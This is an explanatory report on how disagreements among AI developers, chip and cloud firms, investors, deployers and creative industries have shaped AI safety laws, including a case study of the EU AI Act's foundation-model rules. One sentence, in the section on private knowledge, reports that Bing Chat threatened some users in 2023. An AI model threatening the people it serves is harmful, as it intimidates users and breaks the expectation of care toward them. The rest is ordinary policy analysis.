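# How divisions among technology companies have shaped AI safety laws

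## Which groups of companies fight over AI safety laws, and what do they want?

AI safety laws aim to prevent severe harm by putting duties on the companies that build or use artificial intelligence. Since 2023 the European Union, several US states and the US Congress have written or debated such laws. The companies these laws would cover have seldom agreed about them. Legislators have rewritten, passed and dropped provisions while the companies argued, but it is much less clear how often the arguments caused those decisions.

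A safety provision is a legal duty meant to reduce severe harm from AI, such as testing a model, publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents, submitting to audits or paying damages. An industry split exists when companies affected by the same bill take opposed positions on it, in public or in documents. The split is decisive if the bill's outcome, or the text of a provision, would probably have been different without it. Splits are easy to find, but it is hard to prove that one was decisive, and any attempt has to start with who would pay for what.

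Most of these laws concern foundation models (called "general-purpose AI models" in the final EU law), which are large models that are trained on broad data and that people adapt to many uses. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable foundation models. Legislators usually identify frontier developers with a training compute threshold, which places extra duties on models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. Sometimes they add a test of revenue or cost. A deployer is a business that uses or builds on a model that someone else made.

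### What each group sells and which duties it resists

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, which customers can use without receiving their inner workings. Google does too, among its other businesses. Frontier safety laws affect these companies first, and the most burdensome requirement for them is probably the third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a developer's safety practices or models, because it can delay a release. OpenAI objected to third-party evaluations and incident reporting when it opposed a California bill in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation and tracks company positions. In Brussels, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took positions that would shift the burden to deployers. OpenAI argued that a model such as GPT-4 should carry strict duties only once somebody adapted it to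 a specific use, and Google DeepMind wanted rules for downstream applications instead of general models.

Anthropic often takes different positions on AI laws from other companies that sell the same kind of product. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for AI legislation in November 2026 and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes the company as at odds with other large firms over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

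An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Mistral in France and, for years, Meta built their reputations in AI by releasing such models. Safety laws are difficult for these companies partly because a developer cannot recall or switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed public letter from July 2026, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Amodei starts from the same fact and argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable.

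Liability for what other people do with a modified model is the most costly duty for open-weight developers, because no amount of care before release can limit it. A legislature can reduce this liability with a liability shield, which protects a company from damages claims if it meets stated conditions. The letter's signers want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which in practice would shift much of the burden from the developer before release to whoever does the damage afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta went further in Brussels and sought exemptions for open-source systems.

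Chip and cloud companies worry more about rules that would reduce the number of AI models or permitted customers. Nvidia sells chips, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers that use them. Every additional model creates demand for this hardware, whoever trained it, so testing and audit requirements barely affect these companies as suppliers. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would require companies to track their AI chips to counter smuggling. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) lists Nvidia among the members of an association that fought the bill. Although the bill is an export rule and not a safety provision, the fight over it shows fairly plainly that hardware sellers fear limits on their sales. On safety, Nvidia has said that people must manage the risks "wherever advanced AI is deployed", which leaves a good part of the duty with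 a model's users.

Platform companies build AI into services with enormous numbers of users. The main example is Meta, which depends on advertising revenue. Requirements to protect children and users' privacy probably burden it more than an audit of a frontier model would. Its main lobbying subjects in the second quarter of 2026 included online child safety, privacy and AI transparency, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

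Venture investors make money when the start-ups they own rise in value. Andreessen Horowitz, which managed $42 billion in 2024, and Y Combinator, which backs very young companies, say they speak for small firms. Paperwork with a fixed cost is a heavier burden for a company of ten people than for Google, and founders fear personal liability even more. In 2024 the two investors campaigned against a bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train, even though it would have bound only the largest developers. They portrayed the bill as a ploy by the market leaders. Economists call this kind of ploy "raising rivals' costs", which means supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself.

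Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* notes that both investors have a plainer interest because they own stakes in OpenAI. The start-up argument also has a credible version, since small companies build on large models. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, warned that the same bill would limit these companies' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary ones.

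Companies that deploy AI are the largest group and the least visible. *Generative Influence*, a study for the campaign group Public Citizen, counted 51 federal lobbyists who reported work on AI in 2025 for Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). That was more than Amazon or Google had. Hospitals, retailers and finance companies also had lobbyists who reported work on AI. The count includes any lobbyist with a single mention of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in a filing, so it shows which companies lobbied on these subjects but very little about what they asked for.

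The expensive duties for a deployer are impact assessments and liability for decisions it makes with someone else's model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a general business lobby, urged Virginia's governor to veto a bill over both duties, citing the effect on smaller businesses. Deployers such as hospitals and banks would presumably prefer that the developer vouch for the model, while developers have argued in Brussels that the rules should apply to its use.

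Publishers, studios and musicians earn money from works that developers use as training material, and they want every developer, open or closed, to have to disclose which works went into a model. Disclosure would cost these groups almost nothing and could be worth a great deal to them, since they can hardly charge for copying they cannot see. Developers have an interest in avoiding disclosure because it could lead to those charges. OpenAI, which is in a copyright fight with *The New York Times*, listed copyright among its federal lobbying subjects in 2026.

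Tanglis and O'Grady count 434 AI lobbyists for media and entertainment companies, but that total includes 100 for Meta and Google, so it overstates the size of the creative lobby.

Hardly any large company fits neatly into one group. Google sells closed models, cloud computing and advertising. Comcast, which owns a film studio, signed the open-weight letter, as did Spotify. In April 2026, Meta departed from its earlier strategy by releasing Muse Spark as a closed model, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release open versions of its new models while keeping some of the largest proprietary. In July, Meta also signed the open-weight letter.

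How a company earns its money is a good guide to what a rule would cost it, but a weaker guide to the position it will take. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* first had 25 signers, and neither OpenAI nor Google was among them. Both joined within days, although they offer mostly closed models. By 3 August the list had passed 270 names, still without Anthropic. The list only partly supports Axios's conclusion that the industry was dividing along economic lines. Signing commits a company to little, but OpenAI and Anthropic still ended up on different sides, even though they have nearly the same business and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

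### How companies reach legislators

The least visible way for companies to influence a bill is to have a lobbyist meet privately with its sponsor or committee staff and propose amendments. In federal filings, companies disclose how much they spent on lobbying and which subjects it covered, but not the wording they wanted added or removed. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta reported spending $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million.

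Bills drafted by companies occasionally leak. In October 2026, someone gave the press a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had written. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced and attacked his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, with over 50 people dead or badly hurt or losses above $1 billion. If those figures had appeared in a federal law without the leak, readers would have had no way to trace them to Anthropic.

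Part of this is public in California, because companies there can register a position on a bill. A company that registers as "oppose unless amended" is in effect publicly requesting amendments. A 2024 Assembly analysis listed Google as "oppose unless amended", Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as opposed.

Public letters tend to make general requests because many signers, often from several of the groups above, have to agree on them. The July 2026 letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and names no bill. Letters are also the form of influence that outsiders see most. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes how researchers found 27 patterns of corporate influence by analysing news articles, a method that will pick up letters and speeches but miss most private requests.

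Trade associations lobby for many companies at once. When five organisations joined TechNet, a technology lobby whose council includes executives of Google and Amazon, Axios (2024) wrote that growing companies join such groups for support and to fight off bills they dislike. Members can also benefit from an association's opposition to a bill without adding their own names to that opposition.

An association can oppose a bill that one of its members supports, because members do not each hold a veto. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* includes a notice that the group's corporate partners cannot vote on or veto its positions. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, follows a "broad consensus", according to its spokesperson. In September 2026 that consensus was against three chip-export bills, including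 the Chip Security Act. Anthropic, then a member, supported all three and resigned from ITI. TechNet may be another example, this time over a safety law. It opposed California's SB 53 in 2025, while Anthropic endorsed the bill. TechNet had earlier announced Anthropic as a new member, but it is unclear whether Anthropic still belonged by then.

Trade group membership makes it harder to count which companies were on which side. The Future of Life Institute records that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through several affiliated groups. Transformer is more cautious, noting that members of a trade group do not necessarily share all its positions. The cautious reading is better where a company has not spoken for itself, although it probably misses some companies that do share their group's position. For example, the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s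 AI Framework* names Meta and Microsoft. It does not name Google, but it does name ITI and TechNet, and Google belongs to both.

A company can also persuade its own government to take up its cause. This influence is strongest in the EU, where national ministers sit in the Council, one of the two bodies that must agree on a law. A government that supports a company's position can argue for it in those negotiations. American companies can get their government's help in other ways. In September 2026, the US Justice Department backed OpenAI in its dispute with *The New York Times* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

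The last channel is election spending, which in the United States runs largely through super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

### How a bill becomes law

Nearly every US state legislature has two chambers. A member introduces a bill in one of them, and a committee holds hearings and may amend the bill, approve it or let it die without a vote. The whole chamber then votes. The second chamber repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. A California Senate bill on AI in 2024, for example, went from the Senate to the Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees and then to its appropriations committee, which looks at cost, and each stage was another chance to ask for an amendment.

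Once both chambers pass a bill, the governor signs or vetoes it, and legislatures seldom reach the large majority needed to override a veto. Lau and colleagues report that on 30 September 2026 alone, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 AI bills and vetoed others that labour unions had backed. A company that has lost in both chambers can therefore still lobby the governor for a veto.

Congress can also pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. OpenAI supported preemption in 2025 and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Future of Life Institute.

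The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council each settle on their own version. Their negotiators then meet with the Commission in a closed negotiation, called a trilogue, to agree on a single text, which Parliament and the Council vote on. Most of the hard bargaining over wording happens in the trilogue, so outsiders usually have to reconstruct it from the opening positions, the final text and any leaks.

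## Why would a company support a safety law that binds it?

In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a bill that would put legal duties on the company itself. Economists and political scientists were explaining such behaviour long before anyone proposed a law on AI models, mostly with examples from trucking, electricity and pesticides. Their explanations have different implications for how much a company's support should count in a law's favour. A company that wants to burden its rivals will support a useless rule as readily as a good one, while a company whose leaders fear the technology has some reason to care whether the rule works.

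### Regulation as a favour to the industry

George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* is the best-known attack on the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation for itself, and the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Unlike a company, the state has the power to coerce. Stigler thought an industry would usually rather have the state keep new competitors out than give it money, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new US trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

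Writers now call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. He also allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that political distortions are common but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

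*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) applied the idea to AI soon after the chief executives of Google and OpenAI had asked for more regulation. It warned that safety standards or limits on computing power could become barriers to entry. The lobbying in Brussels to shift duties onto deployers looks more like an ordinary attempt to avoid costs, since such duties do little to keep new developers out.

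### What a company gains when its rivals pay more

Stigler mostly treated an industry as a single actor, but *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives one reason companies in the same industry might want different things. It models a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. If something raises the small firms' costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more, sell more or both. The dominant firm gains even if its own costs go up, as long as the price it can get for its original output rises by more than its average cost. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require a period of losses, and it can pay off without driving any competitor out of business. The paper lists product standards and other government regulations among the ways to raise rivals' costs.

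A company gains from a rule if the profit on the extra sales it brings exceeds the cost of compliance. Suppose a company has a profit margin of 50% and compliance costs it $30 million a year. It then needs $60 million a year in extra sales to break even. If its small rivals sell $400 million a year between them, the rule has to move 15% of those sales to the company.

Now suppose the legislature exempts the small rivals. They pay nothing to comply, so the law gives them no reason to raise their prices or leave the market, and the company is $30 million worse off. Other large companies also have to comply, and if their costs are about the same as the company's, their customers have no new reason to switch to it.

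The remaining explanation is that the law costs some large companies much more than others. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) models two firms that sell the same product under a rule that adds to the cost of every unit. If the rule adds *a* to a firm's own unit cost and *b* to its rival's, the firm's profit is (α + *b* − 2*a*)²/9, where α is the strength of demand. Profit rises with stricter regulation only if *b* is more than twice *a*. With a smaller advantage, the firm wins some sales from its rival but loses more on the sales it already had, so both firms should oppose the rule.

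Xcel Energy, a Colorado utility, opposed a state standard for renewable energy in 2004, but voters approved it anyway. According to Kennard, Xcel then discovered that it could comply with little effort while its biggest competitors, older gas plants, faced a far heavier burden. By 2007 it had joined the campaign for a stricter standard.

Kennard also looked for the pattern in lobbying on a climate bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009, using data on 8,216 listed companies. Companies were more likely to lobby for the bill when a larger share of their competitors were in areas that depended on coal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with a probability of lobbying for the bill about 70% above the base rate. Coal dependence in a company's own area made no significant difference. Kennard calls the estimates "purely correlational", but they are consistent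 with companies caring about relative costs.

Many safety duties on AI developers fit these models badly. In both models, the important costs grow with output, and Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on such costs. But a published safety plan costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost like this mainly hurts companies too small to spread it over many customers, and thresholds for computing power and revenue exempt those companies.

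The charge that safety laws protect market leaders is therefore weak against a law that exempts small firms, although critics made it against California's SB 1047, which had a cost threshold. It is more plausible when a start-up is growing towards the threshold, because the start-up may face the full cost of complying just as it becomes a serious rival. It is also more plausible when a law covers a large open-weight developer, which may be unable to perform some duties at any price, such as controlling copies of its model that other people have modified. That is a far greater difference in costs than Kennard's model requires.

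An exemption for small firms, however, is poor evidence of what the leading companies wanted. Stigler observed that political decisions tend to give small firms more than the market would. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. Menon, Nissen and Osgood report in *Climate Regulation's Effects on Business and Public Support for Climate Action* that people support regulation less when they think it hurts small firms. Legislators therefore have their own reasons to spare start-ups, and a leading company that wanted a barrier to entry might well fail to get one.

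### Moral allies and private knowledge

A company can rarely get a rule passed by admitting that it will hurt competitors. When the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he might get rid of costly ones. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the laws that closed American bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because their legal competitors had to close.

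In AI, the Baptists would be campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be developers that can comply more cheaply than their rivals. The comparison helps explain how a rule gathers support, but it is much less useful for judging the rule, since a bootlegger's profits are no evidence about whether Sunday drinking does harm. It also doesn't show whose support was necessary. If the Baptists would have won alone, the split between bootleggers and bar owners didn't affect the outcome.

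Companies can also supply the evidence for a rule. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had once sold under patent. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, explains such requests as a commercial strategy, because a ban on an old product removes competition for a newer, patented one. According to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), Perlman examined changes between 1996 and 2015 in the pesticide residues that US rules allow on food, and found that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes even after accounting for the pesticides' main safety characteristics.

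AI developers have a similar advantage, because they know more about their models' failures than legislators do and can mostly choose what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing, threatened some users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the incident, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

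Casper and colleagues worry mainly about companies that do the opposite of Perlman's strategy and cite a lack of evidence to delay rules, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries did. They found that a prominent article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. Their concern is a reason to take a company's support for disclosure duties somewhat more seriously than its support for other rules, because a developer that accepts a duty to report incidents gives up some control over the evidence. That control may be worth more to the developer than the cost of the paperwork.

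### Support as a tactic and support from conviction

Some companies support rules they would rather not have. In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) studied corporate strategies during the making of the EU's carbon market and argued that whether a company opposes, hedges, supports or stays out depends on whether a rule would help or hurt it and how much pressure for regulation it perceives. A company that expects to lose can oppose the rule while the pressure is low. Once the pressure is high, it makes more sense to hedge by accepting some regulation in order to influence the rules.

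*Breaking ranks* (Drahos, 2025) found similar behaviour among oil and gas companies facing US methane rules between 2014 and 2021. When a law looks inevitable, a company that dislikes it may announce its support to gain access to the people drafting it. A company that likes a rule may also oppose it in public, because it needs the goodwill of other companies in its trade group in later policy disputes. One executive told Drahos that companies do not want one issue to compromise their ability to influence other issues.

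The date of a company's endorsement therefore matters a good deal in judging its motives. A company gives up little by supporting a bill that is about to pass, and may gain some influence over amendments. Its support is harder to explain as a hedge when most of the industry is still trying to defeat the bill.

The simplest explanation is that the company's leaders believe the risk is real. Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI and Anthropic both published statements in early 2023 about putting safety first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worried that other developers might not apply the same safety standards as OpenAI and argued that regulation should impose them. Careful testing takes time and money, so a careful developer risks losing customers to a careless one, and a law that binds both removes that disadvantage.

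A cynical company in the same position would want the same law, because it has already paid for its safety work and would like its rivals to pay as well. Vipra and Korinek point out that OpenAI was commercialising its products rapidly while expressing these concerns, though a sincere company that needed money for computing power might have done the same.

A company's support for a provision is evidence of conviction rather than self-interest only if the provision would cost the company more than its rivals, or if supporting it brings no sales. Anthropic's resignation from ITI over chip controls is weaker evidence of conviction than it looks, because Anthropic sells no chips and could benefit if foreign competitors get fewer.

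Changes in ownership may provide a better test of companies' motives in the next few years. *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) found that the US companies most exposed to short-term investors oppose climate policy more than others do. If OpenAI's or Anthropic's support for safety laws fades after its planned share sale, conviction will seem a less important reason for that support.

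### Does a divided industry lose more often?

Less research covers whether splits among companies change laws than why companies split. Mark Smith analyzed US lawmaking after the Second World War in *American Business and Political Power* (2000), drawing on the positions of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. He found that united business loses legislative battles unless the public is on its side, although many people assume that business is most powerful when it is united. The issues that unite companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media attention, so voters learn enough about them to hold their representatives to account.

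If Smith is right, a safety law can pass even when the industry is united. But his finding concerns business as a whole, and a dispute among AI developers over the details of audits may get far less attention than a tax bill. His mechanism would then give legislators less protection from lobbying.

The largest study of lobbying in Washington, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), gives another reason for caution. It followed a random sample of 98 issues on which groups lobbied the federal government. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015), which used the same sample, says the issues date from 1998 to 2002. *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner, 2008) counted 214 "sides" across them, or slightly more than two per issue. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences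 in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, and the existing policy had a very large advantage.

Most attempts to change policy fail, so an AI bill that fails during an industry split needs no special explanation. A law that passes is more informative, because its supporters had to overcome the advantage of the status quo. The same is true of attempts in Congress to override state laws, since these would also change existing policy.

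Companies may still have influence even though resources have a small effect. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that spending on the two sides tends to cancel out, but the positions of a few entrenched groups at the top still affect what passes. If so, one major company's defection could matter more than a large difference in lobbying budgets.

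Kennard's model predicts that a split between companies can produce stricter rules. If compliance becomes cheaper for the company that already has a cost advantage, average costs fall and the cost gap widens, and both effects lead to stricter rules. If compliance becomes cheaper for the other company, average costs also fall, but the gap narrows, which gives the advantaged company less reason to lobby for the rule. The model assumes that policymakers respond to campaign contributions as well as to their own views, so it shows how a split could be decisive but is not evidence that one has been.

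### Three tests for a decisive split

The timing test is whether a bill's text changed in the way a company asked, after it asked. In climate policy, for example, Kennard reports that the drafters of a 2009 bill modelled it directly on a proposal published by a business group that included BP, Alcoa and Duke Energy. A match like that makes influence likely, but it doesn't prove that the request caused the change, because the sponsor may have already planned it or heard the same request from others. The lack of a public request proves even less, because companies make so many requests in private. Companies can also influence a bill's text without getting it enacted, as happened when the climate bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate.

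The comparison test is to check whether the same provision fared differently under a different coalition. Stigler ran an early version on the weight limits that 48 states had set for trucks by 1932–33. He expected tighter limits in states where rail journeys were short, because railways competed with trucks mainly over short distances, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. Both predictions held, but limits were also looser where the roads were better, which is a good public-interest reason to allow heavier trucks.

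States differ in many ways besides their lobbies, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Stigler could compare 48 states and Perlman thousands of pesticide rules, but only a handful of AI safety bills exist. Legislators also read each other's bills, so a provision that fails in one state may pass in the next because someone has fixed it.

Under the rival-cause test, the available evidence does not show that the split was decisive if something else explains the result equally well, such as an election, a scandal, a governor's own opinions or the merits of the provision. The test cannot show that the split had no effect, because two causes can each have been enough to produce the result.

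When legislators delete a provision, the influence of lobbying is hardest to separate from that of the provision's own merits. Companies tend to attack a provision where it is weakest, so a badly drafted duty will attract industry opposition and also give legislators doubts of their own. If they delete it, the record may look the same whether the lobbying or their own doubts persuaded them.

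## How did European start-ups nearly remove foundation models from the EU AI Act?

In November 2023, a few weeks before negotiators hoped to finish the EU AI Act, the governments of France, Germany and Italy asked them to drop its binding duties for foundation models. Two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had lobbied for this. Large American developers wanted much the same thing, while an association of small technology companies wanted strict duties for the biggest model makers. The final law does bind foundation models, so the three governments lost on the main point. But it exempts most of them from the risk assessments that the European Parliament had voted for, and it is unclear how much of that change the start-ups caused.

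### From no duties to two tiers

The Commission's April 2021 proposal based its rules on an AI system's intended use. A system for law enforcement, for example, would need a risk assessment, while most others would face few or no requirements. The proposal had no rules for foundation models.

The Council's position then changed several times as its presidency passed between governments, according to Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023). Slovenia proposed that the law should cover a general-purpose system only once somebody sold or used it for a regulated purpose. In 2022 France instead proposed duties for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The Czech presidency wanted such systems to meet every high-risk requirement. So France supported rules for general-purpose systems before Mistral existed, and later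 tried to remove them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, the two members of Parliament in charge of the bill proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk by default. Parliament dropped that idea before adopting its position in June 2023. Its new Article 28b instead set duties for developers of foundation models, whatever the models were used for. Developers would have to show that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

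Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) attributes the softer text to lobbying and found that members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings on AI in March alone. The group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and favoured stricter rules. The March proposal also drew an objection on its merits from Axel Voss, a conservative German member, who complained that it would label many harmless activities high-risk.

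In the trilogue, governments worried that Parliament's text was still too broad. By 24 October the negotiators seemed to have agreed on two tiers of duties, and Parliament gave up its plan for uniform ones. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November. Under it, all developers of foundation models would have to document their models' capabilities and limits and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and submit to audits. The negotiators had not settled how to define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted a definition in the law itself.

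### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha asked for

Both start-ups wanted the law to regulate applications, not the models themselves. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, said in October 2023 that he would regulate use cases but "foundational technology not at all", according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the magazine that rules should target "applications, not infrastructure". He argued that only this would prevent American companies from capturing the regulation.

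The start-ups also opposed the tiered plan, which is a bit odd. Its heavier duties would have fallen mainly on American companies, so a start-up trying to raise its rivals' costs should have welcomed it. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, estimated that the upper tier would include about ten providers, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

The main reason it did not is probably that Mistral and Aleph Alpha both hoped to build much bigger models, and nobody knew where the line would be. Mistral had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding, and Aleph Alpha had just announced $500 million in funding. Their governments also seem to have worried about reputation. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the governments wanted the same commitments from companies of every size so that customers would not trust smaller European developers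 less.

Mistral's most important link to the French government was Cédric O, secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. O became a co-founder and shareholder in April 2023 and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a French parliamentary inquiry. In June 2023 he helped organise a letter in which more than 150 executives warned that Parliament's text regulated foundation models too heavily. That summer Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels with O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. In October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral.

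As a minister, O had called for more regulation in Europe, even if its rules differed from American ones. Questioned under oath in May 2026, he denied that his position had ever changed and said that the provisions he objected to had appeared only in September 2023. That date is roughly right for the tiers based on computing power, which he criticised most at the hearing. But he had already attacked Parliament's rules for foundation models in his June 2023 letter.

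Aleph Alpha's ties to the German government were partly commercial. The state of Baden-Württemberg used the company's technology in public administration, and the federal digital minister hoped to do the same. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, appeared at the press conference where the company announced its funding and said Europe would gain little from having "the best regulation but no European companies". He also named Aleph Alpha as an example of a company that might struggle with rules that a very large company could manage.

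American companies had argued for longer that the Act should regulate the risk of applications and not the technology. Microsoft urged the Commission to take this approach in March 2023, and OpenAI had done so before it released ChatGPT. The companies disagreed more about the tiers. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft asked for rules that covered only the most capable models. A few days later, Google called on negotiators to reject the upper tier. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles.

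In October, the start-ups' interest matched Google's quite closely, but Microsoft's only in part. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was an obvious candidate for the upper tier, so Microsoft's position looks like a concession to rules it already expected. Microsoft wrote the paper four days before the tiered plan became public.

### The November breakdown and the December deal

The agreement fell apart on 9 and 10 November. At a Council working group meeting on the 9th, several governments, led by France, Germany and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators then walked out of the talks two hours early. Kohn and van Neerven date the walkout to the 9th, but Kai Zenner, who advised Voss, remembered leaving the room on the Friday, which was the 10th. Zenner said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*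 that he would have put the Act's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%".

The three governments needed the support of only one more to block the Act in the Council. Under the EU treaties, four governments can block a law if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy together represent nearly half.

They circulated a joint paper on 18 November, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which are short documents describing what a model can do, how it works and where it fails. A European authority would monitor compliance, but there would be no sanctions at first. The governments presented this as an interim arrangement that was better than untested legal norms, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Bareis (2023), in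 *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, reported that even Voss, who had resisted the March proposal, said Parliament could not accept the paper.

The Commission offered a compromise the next day. It kept the two tiers, but TIME, which saw the text, reported that the most powerful models would face only an additional non-binding code of conduct. Kohn and van Neerven read it as keeping some extra monitoring duties but not mentioning sanctions. The compromise was the closest the start-ups came to winning. Two officials told TIME that negotiations would probably centre on it. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that talks were still stuck on 27 November.

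The last round began on 6 December, and by early the next morning the negotiators had provisional terms for foundation models. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* describes how they then got stuck on law enforcement. The talks were secret, so it is hard to establish why the three governments gave way. Time pressure probably contributed, because European elections were due in June 2024, and without a deal by about February the whole Act might have had to wait for a new Parliament.

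Article 51 of the final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Article 55 sets four duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests designed to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. Developers can use a code of practice to show they comply. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic duties but not from any of these four.

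| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models with duties** | All foundation models | All foundation models, whatever the developer's size | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| **Basic duties** | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks; document and register the model | Publish a model card; follow a code of conduct | Document the model; inform deployers; meet copyright and training-data duties |
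| **Extra duties for the most powerful models** | None, since all models carry the same risk duties | None | Evaluate and test; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
| **Outside checks** | Independent experts as one way to assess a model | A European authority monitors the code | The EU's AI Office can evaluate models; no routine third-party audit |
| **Penalties** | Fines | None at first, possibly later | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

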